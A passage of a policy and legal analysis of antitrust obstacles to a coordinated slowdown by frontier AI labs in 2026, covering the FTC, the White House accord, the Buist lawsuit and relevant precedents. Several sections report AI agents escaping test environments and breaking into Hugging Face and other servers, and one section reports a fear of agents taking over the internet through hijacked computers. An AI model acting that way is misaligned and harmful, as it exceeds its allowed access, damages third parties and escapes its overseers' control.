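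Ferguson promised lawmakers in April that the FTC would pursue fraud and deceptive claims while leaving general regulation of AI to others (Koenig 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). In August he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and would not say how many labs were enough. He worried more that monopolies in chips, energy and construction could squeeze the labs that depend on them. Khan's staff had raised much the same concern about chips and cloud computing.

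The FTC's inquiry into the labs' safety is a clearer departure from the hands-off approach. On September 30, 2026, the commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the risks their products pose to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and carried out cyberattacks. In one case, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed this break-in in July.

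On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. A person familiar with the inquiry told Curi (2026, *Scoop*) that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and that the agency plans to make executives testify. The inquiry concerns consumer protection. A deception case against a lab that hid incidents would fit Ferguson's preference for policing false claims.

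Khan's FTC had the same power but, as far as its publications show, never used it to investigate AI that broke out of a test. The agency therefore did more about this danger after the neo-Brandeisians left, though Ferguson also had much more to investigate because of the incidents. Part of his suspicion of the labs would be familiar to Khan's supporters, since he has accused AI companies of frightening the public into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors out.

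Ferguson also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body on advanced AI. In October the group told the whole industry to report safety incidents immediately and fix them. Ferguson is therefore helping to set the president's AI policy while investigating the companies it covers. Before *Slaughter*, he could have pointed to the commission's independence if anyone asked whether the investigation was political.

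### Is "retreat" the right word?

The administration does not describe these changes as a retreat. Ferguson told MLex that this "isn't 2000s Republicanism" and that he wants to bring a record number of cases. Officials say they enforce the law without regulating, and that a settlement can fix a harmful merger without stopping a useful one. They also defend political control as democratic. In Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*, Woodward says it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders to simply defer to unelected officials.

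The large technology cases support this account. In November 2025, the FTC lost its suit over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, when a judge counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors. The FTC appealed in January. The Justice Department is appealing a judge's refusal to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and has asked another judge to break up Google's advertising business. Ferguson says he has spent more on the Amazon case, due for trial in 2027, than on any other since he became chair. However, Trump's first administration brought the Meta case and the case over Google's search engine, so both reflect bipartisan distrust of large platforms more than loyalty to Khan's ideas.

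Some of Trump's appointees hold similar ideas. Meador wrote in November 2025 that massive corporate interests had more power over people's lives than ever before. He has also cited research suggesting that companies can neutralise young competitors by hiring their staff. Candeub argues that the size of the largest platforms threatens democratic debate, which resembles the last question in Wu's test. At his Senate hearing, he interpreted the consumer welfare standard as covering more than prices, according to FGS Global's *Candeub confirmation hearing sharpens the enforcement agenda, leaves the independence question open*. The consultancy doubted that his superiors would let him act on that interpretation.

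Antimonopoly advocates put more weight on who won the internal fights. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, told Hoffman after Slater's removal that his hope for "a populist realignment on the right is slipping away". He conceded that such populists still existed but were increasingly absent from government. Semafor argues, more harshly, that Trump's interest in antitrust was only ever about online speech, and that the White House had little reason to continue once Elon Musk owned X and other platforms had stopped policing political posts. In the same period, Ferguson wrote to Apple's chief executive complaining that Apple News ranked conservative outlets too low.

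"Retreat" is a fair description of merger enforcement, where the agencies investigate less and settle more. It fits the Big Tech cases poorly, and it is wrong about AI safety, where the FTC has become more active. The speech explanation is also overstated, since it does not account for Ferguson's spending on a case about Amazon's treatment of merchants and shoppers. But the advocates are more convincing about independence. An official with Meador's opinions now keeps his job only while the president wants him there, and Slater's removal suggests that an official who resists a settlement can be forced out.

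State enforcers have taken over some of the work. When the Justice Department settled with Live Nation, a group of states continued the case without it, and in April 2026 a jury found that the company had broken the antimonopoly laws. California and other states are also fighting mergers that the department cleared. Colorado and Washington now require companies to notify them of certain deals. Candeub told senators that he hoped to work with the states towards consistent enforcement. That may be hard while states are in court fighting deals that his department approved.

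### Does weaker enforcement protect a safety agreement?

Weaker federal enforcement would help the labs most by reducing the risk of criminal prosecution. Only the Justice Department can prosecute under the Sherman Act, so executives who agreed on a pause would have little fear of prison as long as the department approved of it. They might also expect the FTC not to act against them if the president had encouraged the agreement.

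That protection could end before the legal risk does. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, and private plaintiffs have four years to sue for damages. If labs signed an agreement in December 2026, both periods would still be running when the next president took office in January 2029. Each new step under the agreement could extend those periods. *Slaughter* would let that president replace the whole commission at once, perhaps with people who share Khan's views.

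Customers could sue for triple damages without waiting for a new president. An official statement in the labs' favour might influence a court but would not bind it.

State attorneys general can also sue under federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents, and the Live Nation verdict shows that a federal settlement does not stop them. FGS Global tells its clients not to treat federal clearance "as the end of the analysis." It is harder to predict whether states would challenge a safety agreement. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of states sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about how safe its chatbot was. Officials who think the labs have been careless might welcome a slowdown, or they might not trust the same companies to run one.

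Political discretion in enforcement adds a risk for the labs. If an agreement stands only because officials have chosen not to challenge it, they can change their minds when a lab displeases them. They could also tolerate a pact among companies they favour and sue over a similar one among companies they don't. A lab would then have reason to give the government what it wanted on unrelated matters, such as what its chatbot says about politics. For neo-Brandeisians, this combines private power over an industry with political favour, much like the alliance of big business and government that Brandeis opposed in the 1930s.

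## What happened when AI companies sought permission to slow down together?

In June 2026, Anthropic offered to join a verified pause, and by November it was proposing legislation for the whole industry. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked the government to relax antitrust law for some conversations between labs. Leaders of three rival labs supported a slowdown within hours. The Trump administration responded with suspicion, and four subscribers sued the labs for conspiring.

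### The June offer and the July letter

In June the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic said that AI had not reached this point but was already speeding up AI research. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company's offer to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". A pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree in advance on what would start and end the pause and who would judge disputes.

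Anthropic saw little use in pausing alone, because that would only change which lab was in front. Felstead points to a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked every lab to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. The labs may also have disagreed with the letter. Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them.

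On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter carried little antitrust risk because the signers were petitioning a government and not making promises on behalf of their employers.

### Amodei's request for a waiver

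On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of models. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, where a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models became that capable would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

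Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators continuous access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Antitrust law mainly affects the second step. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Such a waiver would let the labs discuss limits on progress, but it might not let them adopt any, because agreeing to limits goes beyond conversation.

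Sam Altman replied within hours that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed publicly the same day. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) also counts Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters, and notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not want to take part in what *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) calls an "AI OPEC", after the oil producers' cartel. A slowdown without Meta would have left a rich competitor free to catch up.

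Altman then went further than Amodei, writing that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to start giving the public confidence in its safety. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) dates this statement to two days after the essay. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

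### The White House accord and the November proposals

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, a company that trains frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent auditor. A committee of independent directors should oversee all of this. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices.

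The accord created no legal duties. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Trump compared it to "a constitution" and called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start". Khan dismissed it as the kind of self-policing that had already failed with social media, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

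The signatories did not agree to limit the pace of development, which probably made it easier for Huang and Zuckerberg to sign. Leaving out a limit also keeps the antitrust risk low, since a lab that hires an auditor is not producing less. The regular meetings are riskier, because competitors could move from discussing safety standards to discussing release plans, and the president's approval would not protect them if they did. In 1940, in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.*, the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had tacitly approved it, because only Congress could have authorised the scheme.

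In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside every frontier lab, a speed limit on self-improvement and government power to block risky training. A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

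A statute would give the labs much stronger legal protection than a waiver. Felstead explains that if Congress ordered developers to stop at certain danger thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because each lab would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress would pass such a law soon.

### What the administration said

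Trump rejected the slowdown almost immediately. Grech reports that Trump said it would give China an advantage and, on September 14, called the idea a "sick conspiracy".

A day earlier, David Sacks, a Trump adviser and his former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, which would rule out antitrust protection. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than official approvals, to discipline AI companies. In August he had attacked the regulation Amodei supported as "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that such an agency would "handicap the U.S. relative to China".

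FTC chair Ferguson said at Georgetown University on September 15 that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were seeking barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers, and said "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson presented this as his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic and said that Trump would set AI policy. The remark was therefore not an FTC decision, but it was unlikely to reassure a lab's lawyers.

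By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked for much less in his essay. Either some companies privately wanted more than he did, or the two sides were describing the same request very differently.

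Ferguson's suspicion of incumbents resembles that of antimonopoly writers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Brandeis would have recognised the worry that dominant companies would use a public danger to protect their position.

But the officials and the antimonopoly critics want different things in place of the exemption. Ferguson treats regulation as part of the threat, because small companies may struggle to comply with it. Khan wants Congress to regulate AI as it once regulated railroads, medicines and nuclear power. Sacks objects to an approval agency largely because it would slow American companies in a race with China, whereas a neo-Brandeisian would oppose a private cartel even if it helped the country win. Hanley and Rao reject the exemption but not all discussion between labs, and they suggest ways to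 structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

Ferguson's warning is sound as a prediction, since rules written for a few large labs could well keep others out, but it is weaker as evidence of motive. A lab that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would also have reason to ask for both a law and an exemption, because the law might take years and the labs could not coordinate in the meantime without legal risk. Sacks is right that each lab may slow down alone without violating section 1 of the Sherman Act, and Anthropic showed with its evaluators that some precautions need no agreement. But his advice doesn't address the labs' stated reason for not slowing down alone. Liability would give each lab its own reason to be careful, but a company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages works better against ordinary accidents than against catastrophes.

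### Is a slowdown a restriction of output?

Amodei distinguishes pacing from halting because labs would keep training models under his plan. That distinction may not help the labs much in court. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) as saying that agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output are ordinarily illegal per se. Labs that agreed to release fewer models would plainly be limiting output. If they agreed to improve their models more slowly, they would be limiting innovation, which the consumer welfare standard also protects.

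Enforcers have challenged agreements to limit innovation before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled by accepting an order that barred such agreements. There is an important moral difference between the cases, because the carmakers allegedly delayed a technology that protects people, while the labs want to delay a dangerous one. But in both cases, competitors would be deciding together how soon customers got a better product.

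Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed several versions of a pause in which one model's failed danger test leads the other labs to stop work on similar models too. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

| Version | What holds the labs to the pause | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Little risk, because each lab decides for itself |
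| Shared auditor | Each lab's separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers pauses | Easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
| Formal agreement | Promises between the labs | Serious risk that a court would find it illegal per se |

The labs would increase their legal risk by making the pause more reliable. Verification and penalties reassure each lab that the others have stopped, but they also give a plaintiff clear proof of an agreement.

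### Could a court still apply the rule of reason?

Felstead thinks a court might treat a pause "more charitably" if test results triggered it and independent monitors checked it. The usual assumption that such agreements exist to exploit customers might not hold, because the danger would be catastrophic and would fall mainly on people who were neither buyers nor sellers. He cites no case in which a court reasoned this way about a pause.

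The *NCAA* case offers the labs limited help. The Court said that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason to a cap on televised college football games because colleges have to agree on some rules to have a sport at all. The colleges still lost. Labs would find it hard to use this reasoning, because each can sell a model without help from the others.

The labs could also argue that their agreement is new. Judges usually put a practice in the per se category only after long experience with it, and they have no such experience with pauses triggered by failed safety tests. But in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Court applied the per se rule to doctors who had agreed on maximum fees, rejecting the argument that judges had too little antitrust experience with health care. A court that saw the pause as an ordinary output limit in an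 unfamiliar industry could treat the labs the same way.

Even if the labs won review under the rule of reason, which would let them present evidence, they might not be able to use safety as a defence. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. Their code of ethics forbade them to discuss prices until a client had chosen one of them. Felstead quotes the Court calling this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so judges could not ask whether it was bad for a particular industry. The Court added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if companies make them badly, so an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the statute.

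Felstead suggests that frontier AI may be "different in kind" because its dangers fall on outsiders. That alone is not a strong distinction, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The labs could argue more persuasively that AI is less regulated than engineering. States license engineers and enforce building codes, so the Court could insist on price competition without leaving safety to the market. AI developers face much less public oversight. But a judge could reply that Congress should fill that gap, rather than courts letting competitors write the rules themselves.

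The decision leaves the labs some room to coordinate. The Court accepted that professional rules can sometimes regulate and promote competition, and it judged them under the rule of reason. Labs that agreed on a common way to measure dangerous abilities could argue that they were helping customers compare models. A slowdown doesn't fit this argument, because its purpose is to reduce competition between the labs on capability.

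Felstead adds that a lab's lawyers might advise against even a defensible pause, since private plaintiffs and states could keep the lab in court for years. He still opposes a general exemption, because he thinks competition enforcers are right to worry about concentration in AI. He wants the agencies to explain when a pause could be judged under the rule of reason.

### Lobbying together and slowing down together

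The labs can lobby together for a slowdown, even though they might not be free to carry one out together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a joint publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint attempts to influence legislation, even when companies want the law to damage competitors. The labs can therefore petition Congress together for limits on how fast they develop AI or for an antitrust exemption. Even if Ferguson is right to suspect their motives, those motives would not make the petition illegal.

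The protection covers the request and any restriction the government then imposes, but not a restriction that companies impose themselves to get the government's attention. In the 1980s, Washington lawyers refused court-appointed cases to get the city to change its law on their fees. In 1990 the Court treated their campaign for higher pay as lawful but their boycott as an illegal restraint. Labs that jointly withheld new models until Congress acted would be in much the same position.

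Private standards meetings are a less obvious antitrust risk. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a private association's annual meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model safety code. Many governments copied that code into law. The Court still refused to treat the vote as lobbying, because the association was private and its members had economic reasons to restrain competition. The signatories of the White House accord expect that governments may later turn their measures into law, but that expectation would not protect them if they rigged a standard against a smaller developer.

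### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18 in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies violated section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and that this made their subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. According to the Associated Press, they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, so their case does not challenge the lobbying that *Noerr* protects.

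The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Stan notes that they have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say that Amodei's essay was an offer, that Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it in their replies, and that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite the request for a waiver as proof that the labs knew they were taking an antitrust risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent.

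An agreement doesn't have to be secret or written down. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, and each could see that the others had received it. The distributors adopted its main demands, and the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy. The plaintiffs can compare Amodei's open invitation to that letter. Lehane's statement may be their best evidence, because it suggests that three of the labs had been working together privately before the essay appeared.

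The comparison fails if the labs did not change their conduct. The distributors put the new terms into their contracts, while the labs mostly endorsed a goal. Altman's most definite promise was to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit what OpenAI sells. Eleven days after the plaintiffs filed suit, OpenAI announced many new products at its developer conference. Lehane's account also omitted SpaceXAI, so the case against that company rests largely on Musk's three words.

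Damages would also be difficult to prove. The plaintiffs would have to show how good each model would have been without the alleged agreement, and how much less their subscriptions were worth as a result. Some subscribers might prefer a model that arrives three months later and makes fewer dangerous mistakes. The plaintiffs would avoid one common obstacle in federal damages cases because they buy directly from the labs.

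Using the waiver request as evidence against the labs would also give companies a reason to avoid consulting officials, and enforcers would then learn about risky agreements later. A court could allow the evidence and still give it little weight, since a cautious company may ask about conduct that turns out to be lawful.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between powerful companies control safety. Neo-Brandeisians would share that objection to private control, but the subscribers want compensation because AI would improve too slowly, which is a fairly traditional consumer welfare argument.

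As of late September, the court had not decided whether the complaint described a plausible agreement or whether the four subscribers could represent the others. The labs can ask the judge to dismiss the case. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, the plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. If they pass that test, they could demand the internal messages that their complaint lacks.

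### Exemption or guidance?

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) described the choice as between "ordinary procompetitive safety cooperation" and "conduct requiring special protection". Most contributors opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies.

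The Chamber chose the contributors, so their answers do not measure opinion among antitrust lawyers generally. The question also favoured the labs, because neither choice described the agreement as an ordinary illegal restraint. Even so, most contributors did not think the labs needed a new statute to protect them.

Guidance would help most with sharing test results or accident reports, where the law is fairly permissive and companies are mainly deterred by uncertainty. It would do less for a slowdown. The agencies could say they would apply the rule of reason to certain pauses, but a judge in a case like *Buist* could still apply the per se rule, or follow *Professional Engineers* and refuse to consider the safety defence. Congress could remove that risk by passing an exemption, or make an exemption unnecessary by ordering the labs to slow down.

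## Why do antimonopoly critics distrust safety rules written by the companies?

Antimonopoly critics distrust safety rules written by AI companies mainly because the people writing them answer to nobody outside the industry. None of the critics sets the argument out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who sets limits on a dangerous technology is making rules for the public.
2. People who make rules for the public should answer to the public.
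3. The leaders of AI companies answer to their owners, and the companies gain from rules that keep competitors out.
4. Rules written by the companies therefore lack authority and will tend to entrench them.

Amodei's September request for a waiver gave the critics something specific to object to. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei wanted the government to mediate safety talks between labs "or at least enable" them, but did not think officials needed to take part. The subscribers who sued the labs accept that each lab may slow down on its own, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

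### When does a safety limit become a rule for others?

A lab that delays its own model is making a business decision that its competitors can ignore. Companies look more like lawmakers when they agree on a limit, search for violations and punish people who never accepted it.

The Supreme Court dealt with such a system in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). The Guild's 176 members made women's clothing. To stop cheaper manufacturers from copying their designs, which neither patents nor copyright protected, they refused to supply any shop that sold copies. The members made more than 60 percent of the garments that sold wholesale at $10.75 or above, so most shops needed some of the Guild's clothing. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them under threat of losing supplies.

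The Guild kept a register of designs and sent inspectors into shops. Its tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy, and retailers could appeal to a higher tribunal. It audited its members' books and fined those who sold to blacklisted shops. Justice Hugo Black, writing for a unanimous Court, called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" that had trespassed on the power of Congress. The Court held that the FTC did not have to hear the Guild's evidence about the harm done by copying. Black added that even if every state had banned copying, the members could not have enforced the law themselves.

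A slowdown with real penalties would need some tools like the Guild's, such as a register of large training runs, inspectors and a way to settle disputes. If cloud companies also refused to rent chips to developers outside the pact, it would closely resemble the Guild. A pact that bound only the labs that signed it would resemble the Guild less, because much of the Guild's power came from coercing shops. A testing method that any developer may ignore is not a rule in this sense. The first step of the critics' argument therefore fits an enforced slowdown much better than it fits most sharing of safety research.

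### Whom should the rulemakers answer to?

The Court has required public accountability even of a body that a state created. North Carolina created an eight-member board to regulate dentistry, and six of the members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Around 2003, salons and shopping-mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injured customers. State law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry, but the board sent at least 47 official letters ordering people to stop, and the cheaper providers left the market.

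When the FTC brought a case against North Carolina's dental board, the board claimed the states' immunity from federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court rejected the claim six to three in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Because working dentists controlled the board, it could have immunity only if the state actively supervised it. The supervisor could not compete in the same market and had to review the substance of the board's decisions, with power to veto or change them. Justice Anthony Kennedy observed that people with two loyalties don't always notice which one is guiding them, so his reasoning did not require the dentists to be dishonest.

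The labs have a weaker claim to antitrust immunity than the dentists did, since no legislature has asked them to regulate anything. A state could in principle give them immunity by authorising a slowdown and supervising it closely enough. An article on the *Big Tech* page of ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, argues that states can facilitate a slowdown without the federal government.

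Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the dental board's status as a state agency should have settled the case. He pointed out that industries capture ordinary regulators too. This is a fair objection to critics who assume that a public body will serve the public, and since *Slaughter* the FTC's commissioners have answered to the president. But outsiders can correct even a captured agency in ways they can't correct a private agreement among companies. The agency usually has to publish its rules and defend them in court, and voters can replace the officials who appointed its members.

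### Would the companies' rules keep others out?

The critics' best evidence of how a safety standard can go wrong is the steel companies' conduct in *Allied Tube*. An expert panel at the National Fire Protection Association had already approved plastic conduit, which threatened the companies' sales, and it needed only a majority at the 1980 annual meeting. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. One company's recruits included a sales director's wife and staff from divisions that sold no electrical products. Leaders on the floor directed the group with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 391.

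A jury found that the steel company on trial had subverted the association's process, though it also found that the company had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. The critics therefore don't need to show that Amodei or Altman is insincere. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a general exemption partly because industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The contributor thought ordinary antitrust analysis could handle legitimate cooperation.

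The same decision helps defenders of private standards. The Court said that such standards can greatly benefit competition if experts judge products on their merits and the procedures stop interested members from biasing the result. The association's electrical code had become influential because much of it was useful. Labs would face the temptation to bias standards seen in *Allied Tube*, but good procedures might control it.

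The labs could also object that they are not ordinary companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. A trust with no financial stake in the company chooses some of those directors. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business. These arrangements may restrain greedy investors, but they don't give the public a vote. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors.

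The critics' argument is weaker when they assume that every limit protects the leaders, because a pause that bound only the leaders could help the followers. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports the concern that a slowdown would consolidate the leading labs' power just as others are trying to catch up. That would happen if the limit also bound the followers, or if only rich companies could afford the testing.

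Amodei makes a similar point in his own defence. According to Fortune, he wrote in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose measures that slow frontier companies down, and that the effect of regulation depends on its content. Rules that apply only above a very high threshold of computing power could indeed spare small developers entirely. But if the labs write the rules, they also choose the threshold and can later lower it to catch a successful challenger.

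### Khan's alternative

On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, Khan wrote that the debate about new regulation was distracting attention from laws that already apply. Enforcers, she said, can charge companies and their chief executives for releasing "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products". Wright (2026), in *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, adds that she cited a 1934 Supreme Court case about candy, *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*

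Keppel sold children penny sweets in packs where a few of the wrappers hid a penny. Some other manufacturers lost sales because they thought this was gambling and refused to copy it. The Supreme Court let the FTC ban the practice as unfair competition, partly because it made honest companies choose between losing business and doing something they thought was wrong. Khan thinks enforcers could use the same law against AI developers whose dangerous conduct pushes rivals to follow.

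An FTC case against the most reckless company is the best antimonopoly answer to the labs' claim that none of them can be careful alone without falling behind. Stopping that company would relieve the pressure on the others without requiring them to agree on anything. This would work well against a definite practice, such as releasing an AI agent without testing whether it can break into other computers. It would be harder to use against training that is simply too fast, because a court would have to decide what speed was unfair. Only the FTC can bring such a case under the FTC Act, so this approach also depends on who runs the agency.

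Khan gave a longer account on October 4, in an interview in ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26* (2026). AI companies had signed the White House accord a few days earlier. She called the technology industry's self-regulation "a proven failure", citing Meta, which she said had concealed evidence that its products were harming children. She found it odd that executives described AI agents repeatedly breaking into other organisations' servers and then presented themselves as helpless. She said that laws on product liability, consumer protection, tort, public nuisance and cybersecurity breaches might apply.

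The interviewer, George Stephanopoulos, asked whether a lab could be liable for an agent it never intended to go rogue. Khan answered that a pattern of dangerous behaviour raises "very serious questions" if the company keeps developing agents in the same way without full safeguards. She compared this with FTC cases against companies that had protected their systems badly. The comparison is sound for civil cases, since a careless company can be liable without intending harm. To prosecute a chief executive, the government would usually have to prove more than carelessness.

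Khan also wanted investigators to find out what the labs had known about their agents, and she wanted Congress to pass new laws. The AI critic Gary Marcus defends the same combination in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation.

Khan relies on existing law but distrusts the federal officials who would enforce it. She told Stephanopoulos to take reports of the FTC's investigation with "a huge grain of salt", because its chair had said Trump decides what the agency does. She suspected the inquiry was meant to preserve political leverage over the labs, and doubted that the administration would send them a credible subpoena. Ten days later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic its demands for information, which counts against her doubt about a subpoena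 but not her suspicion about leverage. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can use most of the laws she listed without waiting for the FTC.

The critics don't all share Khan's view of the danger. Bedoya, her former colleague at the FTC, called talk of AI wiping out humanity a "hyperbolic strawman" that companies were using to justify a "cartel of billionaire AI companies". He thought the companies had a commercial motive, because open models threaten their business. The Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), written before the slowdown dispute, hardly discusses catastrophe. It asks for cloud computing to be regulated as a public utility, and says a government that lets companies profit from breaking the law creates a "race to the bottom".

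Tim Wu, the AI Now Institute and Matt Stoller, who writes an antimonopoly newsletter, do not appear to have published a detailed position on the slowdown. Wu's earlier writing counts the manipulation of standards as a foul, which gives some indication of his view but not enough to know what he would say about a pause.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The critique looks different when applied to existing bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum funds safety research and publishes advice on testing and managing dangerous models. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities.

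The Forum's record does not support the charge of private lawmaking. Unlike the dressmakers' Guild, the Forum has no tribunals, and a developer that ignores its advice can still train and sell models. Competitors and critics can read most of what it publishes, and use or criticize it.

The Forum still deserves suspicion because its founders limited membership to organisations that build frontier models, as the Forum defines them, and show a strong commitment to safety. Small developers and the public therefore have no vote on its advice. If a government, an insurer or a cloud company later made that advice compulsory, the largest labs would have written the terms on which others could compete, much as the steel companies tried to do.

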